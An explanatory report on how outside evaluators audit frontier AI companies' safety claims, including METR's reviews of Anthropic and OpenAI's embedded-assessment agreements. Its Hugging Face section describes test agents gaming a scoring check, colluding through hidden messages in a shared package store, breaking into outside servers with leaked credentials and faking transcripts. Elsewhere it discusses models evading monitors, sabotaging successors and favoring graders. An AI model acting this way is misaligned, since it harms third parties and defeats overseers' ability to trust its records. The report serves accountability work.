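Most of this work checked Anthropic's claim against evidence the company supplied. An adversarial auditor would have looked for a counterexample by trying to get a model to sabotage something without alerting the company's monitors. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of model misbehavior, but dropped the idea after talking to Anthropic's researchers because the monitors were meant to detect different behavior. In 2026 METR adversarially tested monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI and found new vulnerabilities at both.

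An auditor who finds no counterexamples still has to work out how much that means. Suppose someone reads 300 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no sabotage. If 1% of all transcripts contained sabotage, the chance of finding none would be

0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 5%

An auditor who finds no cases of a behavior in 300 transcripts can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But if the auditor recognizes only half the cases, the chance of finding none at a true rate of 1% rises to 0.995<sup>300</sup>, or about 22%. The auditor would then need about 600 transcripts to be as confident as before. For a model used in a million sessions, even a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 cases.

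The calculation also assumes that the auditor samples from all the relevant transcripts, but a company may not know where they all are. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the company found a set that its scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It might not have found the fourth incident if it had not been preparing for an outside review.

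#### Reporting confidence and limits

An auditor should say how strongly the evidence supports a claim, because a pass or fail would leave out too much. METR "mostly" agreed with the claim about hiding reasoning. It rated its main objection "significant", meaning that the objection added real doubt but didn't change the report's overall conclusion. METR accepted that conclusion partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic dealt with many of these, so the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones.

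The auditor should also publish what it could not check and what it is not allowed to reveal. METR examined Anthropic's redactions, found them reasonable, and identified the ones that mattered to its assessment. But it could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, so readers do not know which assumptions the company confirmed. Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication. Anthropic made no changes, and METR understood informally that the review was meant to protect confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions.

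### How much assurance an audit can give

Two audits can reach the same verdict on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much people can rely on an audit, not how safe the company is.

AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular AI system, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, the auditor needs more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more broadly at risks across the company. At AAL-3, the auditor would assume even less and examine more of the company's systems and procedures. AAL-4 would be a continuous audit that lets the auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

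In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing assessments at AAL-1. They wanted every frontier developer to start with audits at that level and the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organizationally feasible. Some of them worked for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if companies wanted deeper audits. This is a reason to be careful with their recommendations, but the distinction between the levels is still useful.

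METR's eleven weeks of work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 seems closer to AAL-2 in terms of access, but an AAL-2 audit is supposed to examine the company's risks more broadly than METR did.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions stop being true. A company can change a model or its safeguards within days, so an accurate finding can soon become misleading. They suggest periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, automated monitoring of fast-changing ones, and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

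#### Access and time

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access for evaluators to assess whatever they are evaluating. The EU's code of practice similarly calls for "appropriate" access. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that neither document explains concretely when an evaluator needs each kind of access. They propose three access levels, which they believe match the different standards of "appropriate" access in the EU code.

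| Access level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the written reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | Significant jumps in ability |
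| AL3 | See all the internals and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

More access mainly helps evaluators avoid false negatives, in which they miss a dangerous ability. It can also prevent false positives, because evaluators who understand a model better are less likely to exaggerate what it can do. Charnock and colleagues think companies can protect their secrets with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and rooms where auditors read documents on site.

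Evaluators also need time to design tests, fix the ones that break and run them again. Charnock and colleagues found that they usually get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, evaluators mostly have to use existing tests and are likely to miss problems those tests do not cover.

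These access levels apply to tests of what a model can do. Even with complete access to a model, an evaluator might not know whether employees follow the company's safety procedures. To audit a claim that they do, the evaluator would also need internal records and interviews with staff.

### METR's later reviews of Anthropic

METR's second review, in March 2026, covered Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed versions from February 11 and March 3 and expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the later one (METR, 2026). METR also had its own evidence to compare with Anthropic's argument, including its measurement of the model's time horizon and early results from unreleased tests (METR, 2026). It again judged the risk low but worried that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the alignment assessment, according to the machine-written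 summary in PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*.

In May, METR reached a harsher verdict. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's conclusion that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR was criticizing the argument, not necessarily the conclusion. As in March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions and expected Anthropic to revise the public one. METR was evidently willing to publish an unfavorable verdict on a company whose cooperation it needed.

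Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, was 186 pages long. In it, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument about misalignment into eight main claims, including that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic does not know about.

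A claim about faults that a company has failed to find is especially hard to audit. Anthropic supports its claim partly with results from its alignment tests. In its 2025 review, METR argued that Anthropic was too confident that a model's awareness of being tested had not distorted such results. A model might learn to recognize tests without ever writing that it has, and repeating the same tests would not reveal this.

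In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could look for flaws in the reasoning but had little independent evidence to check it against. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described METR as questioning the report's methods but agreeing that the risk was low. METR made minor changes to its review after hearing from Anthropic but kept its conclusions.

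METR had much better evidence for its November review of the section on automated research, which it did during its long assessment at Anthropic. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement matters even if the immediate danger was low, because an early-warning threshold is useful only if the company notices when a model has crossed it.

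Together, METR's two reviews covered the sections on misalignment and automated research, but not those on chemical and biological weapons. In the August report's section on those weapons, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests. An auditor might have found the gap sooner by testing the filters, but probably not by only reading the company's account of them. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not.

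If Anthropic had drawn a false conclusion from a weak argument, METR would probably have criticized the argument, as it did in May. It also had some chance of finding honest mistakes about the evidence, and in 2025 it prompted Anthropic to correct one about training. METR would have been much less likely to catch a deliberate lie, at least before it gained more access in the autumn of 2026. It would probably also have missed a model that had fooled Anthropic's own tests, because the earlier reviews relied heavily on them.

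### The Hugging Face investigation

An auditor reviewing a risk report starts with the company's argument, but the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face hack had to reconstruct an event. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions.

#### What the agents did

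OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through a particular vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. An estimated 30–40% of the programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed that other agents were using the same store of software packages and began leaving messages there by creating folders with long names. Redwood Research and METR found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way between July 8 and July 13.

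Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They held off submitting it because they thought the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. The agents spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had never set up. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the group.

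The attack grew out of this effort. The agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show them how the scoring worked. On July 10, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, the agents used malicious datasets to break in and were soon running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. They recognized that it was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group's research, and they were generally inclined to help one another.

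The agents also found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, which matters because auditors often treat transcripts as a record of what a model did. About 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators acknowledged that they might have missed more sophisticated ones.

#### How the investigators checked the evidence

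The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Their early drafts raised questions about the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the attack. On the last visit they received a set of 1,196, which came from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The sets overlapped, and the investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in all.

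The larger set let them check whether any agents were missing. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the messages. If OpenAI had withheld the transcripts of agents that wrote a tenth of the messages, about ten of the 100 would have had no matching transcript. But OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so this check could not detect anything missing from both.

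Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI but took no payment. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the analysis, the model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying to them but could not rule out that it had.

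#### What remained out of reach

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not use. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could ask for data from OpenAI's systems but could not search those systems themselves.

The agreement also left out important questions. The investigators did not examine how the behavior arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. They also did not examine the message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13.

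OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except the general scope and terms. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They acknowledged that they had made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents.

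OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day that the outside investigators published their 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment had informed its analysis. But the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and had not checked its claims, so their work is not an endorsement of it.

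One commenter on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. METR and Redwood Research praised OpenAI for bringing them in early and sharing more data when they asked, and thought the investigation set an excellent precedent.

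The investigators could have caught a false statement about what most of the agents did during the attack. For example, if OpenAI had said that a few agents acted independently, the 70,000 messages and files would have contradicted it. The investigators were much less able to test a claim that nothing similar had happened before, or that OpenAI's released models would never behave this way.

METR said in July that a more thorough investigation should let investigators search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It also suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behavior changed. Outsiders would probably need that kind of access to test a claim that OpenAI had fixed the cause.

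## What changes when evaluators work inside a company?

Evaluators embedded in an AI developer can examine how the company trains a model and how its employees use it, which outsiders cannot learn by testing the finished product. But the company controls the offices, the computers and the confidential information, so the value of the work depends heavily on the terms of access. In October 2026, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access close to that of its own risk staff. OpenAI reached narrower agreements with four organizations in November, and within three weeks it was arguing publicly with one of them about how much it would show.

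### What tests of a finished model miss

As METR warned in 2025, a model can do harm inside a company before any outsider tests it for release. Apollo Research suggests, for example, that a misaligned model might try to sabotage the training of its successor. Testing the model also would not reveal whether the company's monitor covers only half of its agents, or whether staff ignore the alarms.

Working inside a company also helps evaluators when a model can detect that it is being tested. They can compare its test results with records of its ordinary work at the company, where there may have been fewer signs of a test.

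Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. With this access, they could report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic says it remains responsible for its models' safety even with evaluators inside the company.

Embedding evaluators may also make it easier to protect secrets. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that a developer can give evaluators deeper access under stronger security controls when they work on its own systems.

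*Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, warns that outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research lack both the time and the model access to test rigorously. Working inside a company solves the access problem but not the shortage of time. Evaluators who can stay only a few weeks may spend much of that time learning how the company's systems work.

### From pledges to terms

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to embedding evaluators. On September 12 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedding evaluators, in posts that the AI Evaluator Forum cited in its September 18 open letter.

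A promise of "employee-like" access is vague, because a new salesperson and a senior safety researcher can open very different files. The letter's signatories therefore asked for the access a company gives senior staff who do comparable risk assessments.

Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is a much weaker commitment than Altman's, because a company could partner with an evaluator without letting it see anything an employee sees. OpenAI presented its November agreements as meeting its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz thought this was plausibly true, but noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

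In the weeks after the pledges, both companies and outside groups argued for the terms they wanted. OpenAI published four areas for assessors to work on and seven principles for how to do it. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense if an evaluator has found a way past a monitor, since someone could exploit it, but there is less reason to delay a finding that a company's public statement was false.

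GovAI wanted developers to begin assessments immediately, covering at least how they monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. It recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate problems.

Apollo Research was excited by the pledges but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if companies ignored their findings when deciding what to build. It wanted evaluators to test specific safety claims and publish the results.

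### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work. They could use internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Boero (2026) emphasized in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company could not veto publication. But it kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

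Anthropic said it wanted the arrangement so that it could be publicly accountable for its decisions without publishing relevant information that would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators could see that information and tell the public what they concluded from it. Anthropic also said it aimed to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

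OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It offered the evaluators access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needed. These could include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible. OpenAI starts with a particular task and gives the evaluator what OpenAI thinks the task requires, whereas an evaluator with employee-like access could look around first and then decide what to investigate.

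METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are doing different work, but enough is known about their terms to compare them.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| **Duration** | August 12 to October 29 for its study of AI research | Four months | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
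| **Open to inspection** | Internal tools and systems, almost as for Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, intervention records and monitoring systems; the two sides dispute the scope | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| **Questions** | How much AI speeds up research, one of METR's own priorities | Four claims based on ones Apollo had proposed | How well OpenAI's alignment tests work, as agreed with OpenAI |
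| **Redaction** | Anthropic can require some redactions; METR can disclose them and say whether its findings depend on them | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information; Transluce can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| **Staff conversations** | METR interviewed about 15 employees | Apollo can publish what it hears only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently | — |
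| **Disputes** | — | OpenAI's general procedure for assessors | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board committee |
| **Payment** | None | — | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| **Publication** | Risk assessments, with no company veto | Two reports | One report, with results on released models only |

METR was unpaid as a matter of policy. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the nonprofit accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though developers have given it access and free use of their models.

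Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it agreed not to publish results about such models. One of the main arguments for embedding evaluators is that dangerous behavior may appear before a model's release, yet Transluce cannot report that behavior to the public. It will give an unredacted version of its findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may act on them, but outsiders will not know what it read.

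Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This should make refusals harder to hide, though it can't replace the missing evidence.

#### OpenAI's other two agreements

OpenAI intends to have METR do two assessments. In the first, METR would search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date for misaligned behavior, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR could sample checkpoints and read both the monitoring records and the records of what the model did in training and tests. Within that run, METR would choose its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it learned more.

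This gave METR considerable freedom within a boundary it did not fully control. If it found signs that a fault began in an earlier run, it might need OpenAI's permission to investigate that run. METR and OpenAI also had a preliminary agreement to retest the company's monitoring, in which METR and Redwood Research staff had found vulnerabilities.

Goodfire's help with monitoring and debugging OpenAI's training runs could make the models safer. But this work is closer to consulting than auditing, and Goodfire would be badly placed to judge later whether the training it had helped fix was safe.

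### Apollo Research's four claims

Apollo Research is investigating whether models ever try to subvert their own alignment and control mechanisms or those of their successors, a narrower category than scheming in general. It would include a model that hides from a monitor so that it can alter another model's training, but not one that lies to a customer to finish a task.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer should be able to make confidently if it wants to keep developing frontier AI safely:

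1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and adversarial tests suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect subversive reasoning.

OpenAI adopted these claims with small changes, one of which may matter. In OpenAI's version, strong evaluations "do not elicit subversion", which an evaluator can establish by running the tests and reporting that they elicited no subversion. Showing that a model has no propensity for subversion is harder because the model might have recognized the tests, so if Apollo finds no subversion, it will still have to consider why.

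The four claims need different evidence. Apollo would check the claim about training by looking for tasks in which the scoring program rewarded a model for getting around its developers. It would check the claim about internal use by searching records of the model's work, and a single clear attempt would prove the claim false. The claim about detection is harder to test, because a model that shows no suspicious reasoning may have had none or may not have written it down.

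Apollo Research has some reason to look closely at training. It reports finding, in earlier joint research with OpenAI, that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favor the preferences of whatever grades them over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. Favoring a grader is not subversion, but an evaluator who tests only the finished model could miss this kind of gradual change.

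Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims. Each will include the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency" and considers an essential part of the pilot. If OpenAI removes evidence, Apollo can tell readers how this affects its conclusions and their ability to check them.

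### What employees can tell the evaluators

Employees can tell evaluators things that are hard to find in records. For example, an engineer might mention that a colleague saw something alarming and reran the training. Without that tip, the evaluator might never know which of thousands of files to open.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo could not simply publish the engineer's account. It would have to establish the finding independently, perhaps from the training records, or get OpenAI to formally attest to it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose that and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule has a legitimate purpose, since an employee may misremember or know only part of the story. But it lets OpenAI decide whether some true but embarrassing statements become public.

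Readers will find it difficult to interpret a refusal. OpenAI might refuse because the information is damaging or because an accurate statement would expose a trade secret, and readers could not tell which reason applied.

OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This makes it very hard for an employee to raise a concern with Apollo without OpenAI knowing. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, also objected that no assessor had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two of the organizations seemed able to talk to employees.

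OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to people who were not on the approved list and that it had a procedure for confirming things they had learned informally. This answers part of the objection, but evaluators can ask to meet a particular engineer only if they already know that the engineer might have something useful to say. Reading ordinary discussions would help them find that out.

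#### The dismissed researchers

Trust between employees and evaluators was already fragile because of OpenAI's disputed firing of three safety researchers over alleged leaks to an outside safety organization. According to NPR, one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organizations that investigated the Hugging Face hack.

The public evidence does not show who was right. A company has to be able to punish people who leak its secrets, and an evaluator's good intentions do not give an employee permission to share everything. But even if OpenAI was justified, other employees may now be more cautious around outside evaluators, especially if they are unsure what they can say. A clear written rule about which conversations OpenAI permits could reassure them, more than a rule that sends unapproved conversations back through the company would.

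After they left, the three researchers said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators. Korbak wrote in November that embedded auditing would work only if auditors really had employee-level access, and called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak had been the company's contact for outside investigators and probably knew what they needed, but he was not a neutral observer, since OpenAI had just fired him.

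### The argument over Apollo's access

On December 4, news outlets reported that Alex Meinke had complained on social media that OpenAI was narrowing Apollo's pilot to one part of one model's training. Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes.

OpenAI's Mark Chen disputed this account of the initial access and said the company was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making", Faisal reported. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

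The two accounts may be partly compatible. In November OpenAI had promised "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data for the first stage of Apollo's work. Chen was describing only the initial access, and one part of one model's training could fit those words. But that would be a strangely narrow reading of an agreement to assess whether training encouraged subversion, whether models attempted it in internal use, and whether monitors would detect it.

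An invented example shows how much a narrow sample could miss. Suppose a training run contains 200 groups of tasks, and four of them reward subversion. If Apollo could examine 20 groups chosen at random, the chance that it would see none of the four is

(180 ÷ 200) × (179 ÷ 199) × (178 ÷ 198) × (177 ÷ 197) ≈ 65%

If it could examine 100 groups, the chance would be about 6%. These figures also assume that Apollo recognizes every bad group it sees.

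OpenAI would probably not choose the sample at random. If OpenAI picked the part of training that worried it most, Apollo might find a problem faster than in the example. If it instead picked the part that was easiest to share, Apollo might find nothing and learn little from that.

With narrow access, Apollo could still prove a claim false by finding one group of tasks that rewarded subversion, but it could not give much support to a claim about the whole run. The pilot could therefore embarrass OpenAI without doing much to reassure anyone, which seems bad for the company as well.

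This dispute is an early test of Apollo's right to explain its limits. The public learned about the problem within weeks, rather than months later in a report's footnote. But Chen's response shows OpenAI may treat disclosure as a pressure tactic. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to complain less often than it could.

The argument also matters for regulation. Faisal points out that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity for it, and has offered outside organizations as an alternative. That alternative becomes weaker when those organizations can see less.

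### How the terms compare with the Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter gives a standard for judging the agreements, whatever Altman meant by "employee-like". Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of AVERI, FAR.AI, SaferAI and Transluce, who all signed it in a personal capacity. Many of the signatories run organizations that would benefit from better terms, but they had also seen the effects of poor ones.

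The signatories want evaluators to have the same relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees doing similar work, with exceptions for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to this than OpenAI's agreements do. METR's team had nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk staff, though not unrestricted access to every internal system. Transluce wrote that its own access was "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access.

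The signatories also want evaluators to be independent, with full editorial control and no other significant commercial business with the company. Transluce has editorial control, subject to the redactions and the ban on results about internal models. Goodfire's agreement fits this condition least well, because Goodfire is helping OpenAI's researchers with their own work. OpenAI's protocols do cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

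Under the Forum's conditions, redactions should be temporary and protect only intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. But OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove "intellectual property and other non-public information". Almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so a company could use this category very broadly. Transluce may tell readers if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but this helps only if it can say enough to make the warning useful.

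OpenAI does better on communication with its board. Transluce can take a disagreement directly to the Safety and Security Committee and will give it the full report. This access could matter more than a public report if directors ask hard questions, although they also have a duty to the organization being assessed.

Companies should bring in several evaluators to cover different risks, according to the letter. OpenAI chose four, but all four are working on alignment and safeguards. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. SecureBio can examine biological risks, which METR's team does not specialize in.

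The remaining condition is protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, so OpenAI cannot punish it by withholding a fee. But Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, and the details are not final. Without making any threats, OpenAI could respond to an unwelcome report by offering less access.

Mowshowitz seems right that OpenAI chose credible partners and deserved credit for doing something nobody had forced it to do, and also that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. He hoped they would lead to fuller access.

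OpenAI defended itself by saying that embedded evaluation has no established standards and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Starting small is reasonable, and Apollo Research itself had proposed beginning training-run assessments with limited access, but Altman had not promised to start small. The lack of agreed standards is also a weaker excuse than it might seem, because the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier.

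### Outside critics or part of the company?

An attacker who understands the defenses can attack them better. METR found new vulnerabilities in both of its tests of internal monitoring, at Anthropic and at OpenAI, and could not have done the same work by sending questions to a public chatbot. Access to staff also helps an adversarial auditor. In 2025 METR managed to interview only one Anthropic employee to check the company's answers. In its work there a year later, it interviewed about 15.

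Working inside a company can also make evaluators more sympathetic to it. They meet its staff every day, learn how hard the problems are and may come to accept the company's view of which questions matter. The company can also influence who does the evaluation. OpenAI, for example, reviews Transluce's team beforehand for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but they mean the evaluator cannot freely choose whom to send.

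METR's November work at Anthropic is the best available evidence that evaluators can work inside a company without simply adopting its opinions. After eleven weeks there, METR still thought Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also reported that Anthropic was speeding up its research, a finding that, according to NPR, prompted calls for new regulation.

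One example cannot show how evaluators will behave after several years of renewed agreements. It also does not show that the public can check the work, since Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence.

Evaluators can avoid some conflicts of interest by refusing to fix the things they assess. If Apollo helped OpenAI design training meant to prevent subversion and later reported that the training worked, it would be judging its own advice. Apollo's earlier research with OpenAI tested such training, so its roles as research partner and auditor are already hard to separate. Separating them completely would have a drawback, though, because the people who find a fault often understand best how to fix it.

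It would help if several groups examined the same claim and could publish their disagreements, as the Forum's signatories want. The four organizations in OpenAI's program have different assignments. If Apollo became too friendly to OpenAI, METR might not notice, because it would be looking at a different training run or question.

### Comparing companies under separate agreements

The separate agreements make it difficult to compare companies. In METR's spring pilot, four companies took part in the same exercise over the same period, and METR collected similar kinds of information from each. In the autumn, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, whereas OpenAI wanted it to look for misaligned behavior in a training run. Even excellent answers to these two questions would not show which company is safer.

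Even with identical questions, unequal access could reverse a ranking. Suppose two companies each have ten serious weaknesses. Evaluators with broad access to the first find six, while evaluators with narrow access to the second find two. The second company would look safer, although both have the same number of weaknesses. If it had fifteen and evaluators found the same share, they would find three, and it would still look safer than the first.

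Transluce will document its conditions according to AEF-1, the Forum's standard. If other evaluators did the same, readers could see when two reports came from evaluators with very different levels of access, although no formula could correct for the difference.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests are the most practical way to compare developers. METR's exercises against monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI are already fairly similar. METR could make them more so by giving testers the same permissions and targets at both companies, such as getting an agent to copy a protected file without setting off an alarm. Apollo's four claims could also be used to compare developers if another developer agreed to have them assessed with the same access.

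## Who checks whether companies keep their safety commitments?

A handful of small outside groups do most of the checking, working mainly from what the companies publish. They can show that a company never wrote the policy it promised, or that it changed "would" to "may" in a later version, but they can rarely show whether employees follow its policies, because most of the evidence is inside the company.

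Most of the promises are in frontier safety policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### How a tracker works

A tracker first collects promises from companies' policies, their agreements with governments and their executives' public statements. A February 2026 dispute over one promise in OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, illustrates the rest of the process. According to Fortune (2026), the policy required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

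The tracker next rewrites the promise as a statement that evidence could prove false. In this case, the statement might be "OpenAI had these safeguards in place before it released any model that it rated High in cybersecurity." Some promises are too vague to rewrite this way. If a company says it "may consider" pausing, no evidence could show that it broke its word, and the "employee-like access" that Altman promised evaluators has no agreed meaning.

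OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, concluded that OpenAI did not appear to have put in place the safeguards required for a model with that rating, and accused the company of breaking California's AI safety law.

A tracker should ask for the company's side before scoring a commitment. OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the policy. It also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report that came with the model. A fair score on this evidence would be "disputed" rather than "broken". But OpenAI published the clarification only when it released the model, so nobody outside the company could have relied on it beforehand.

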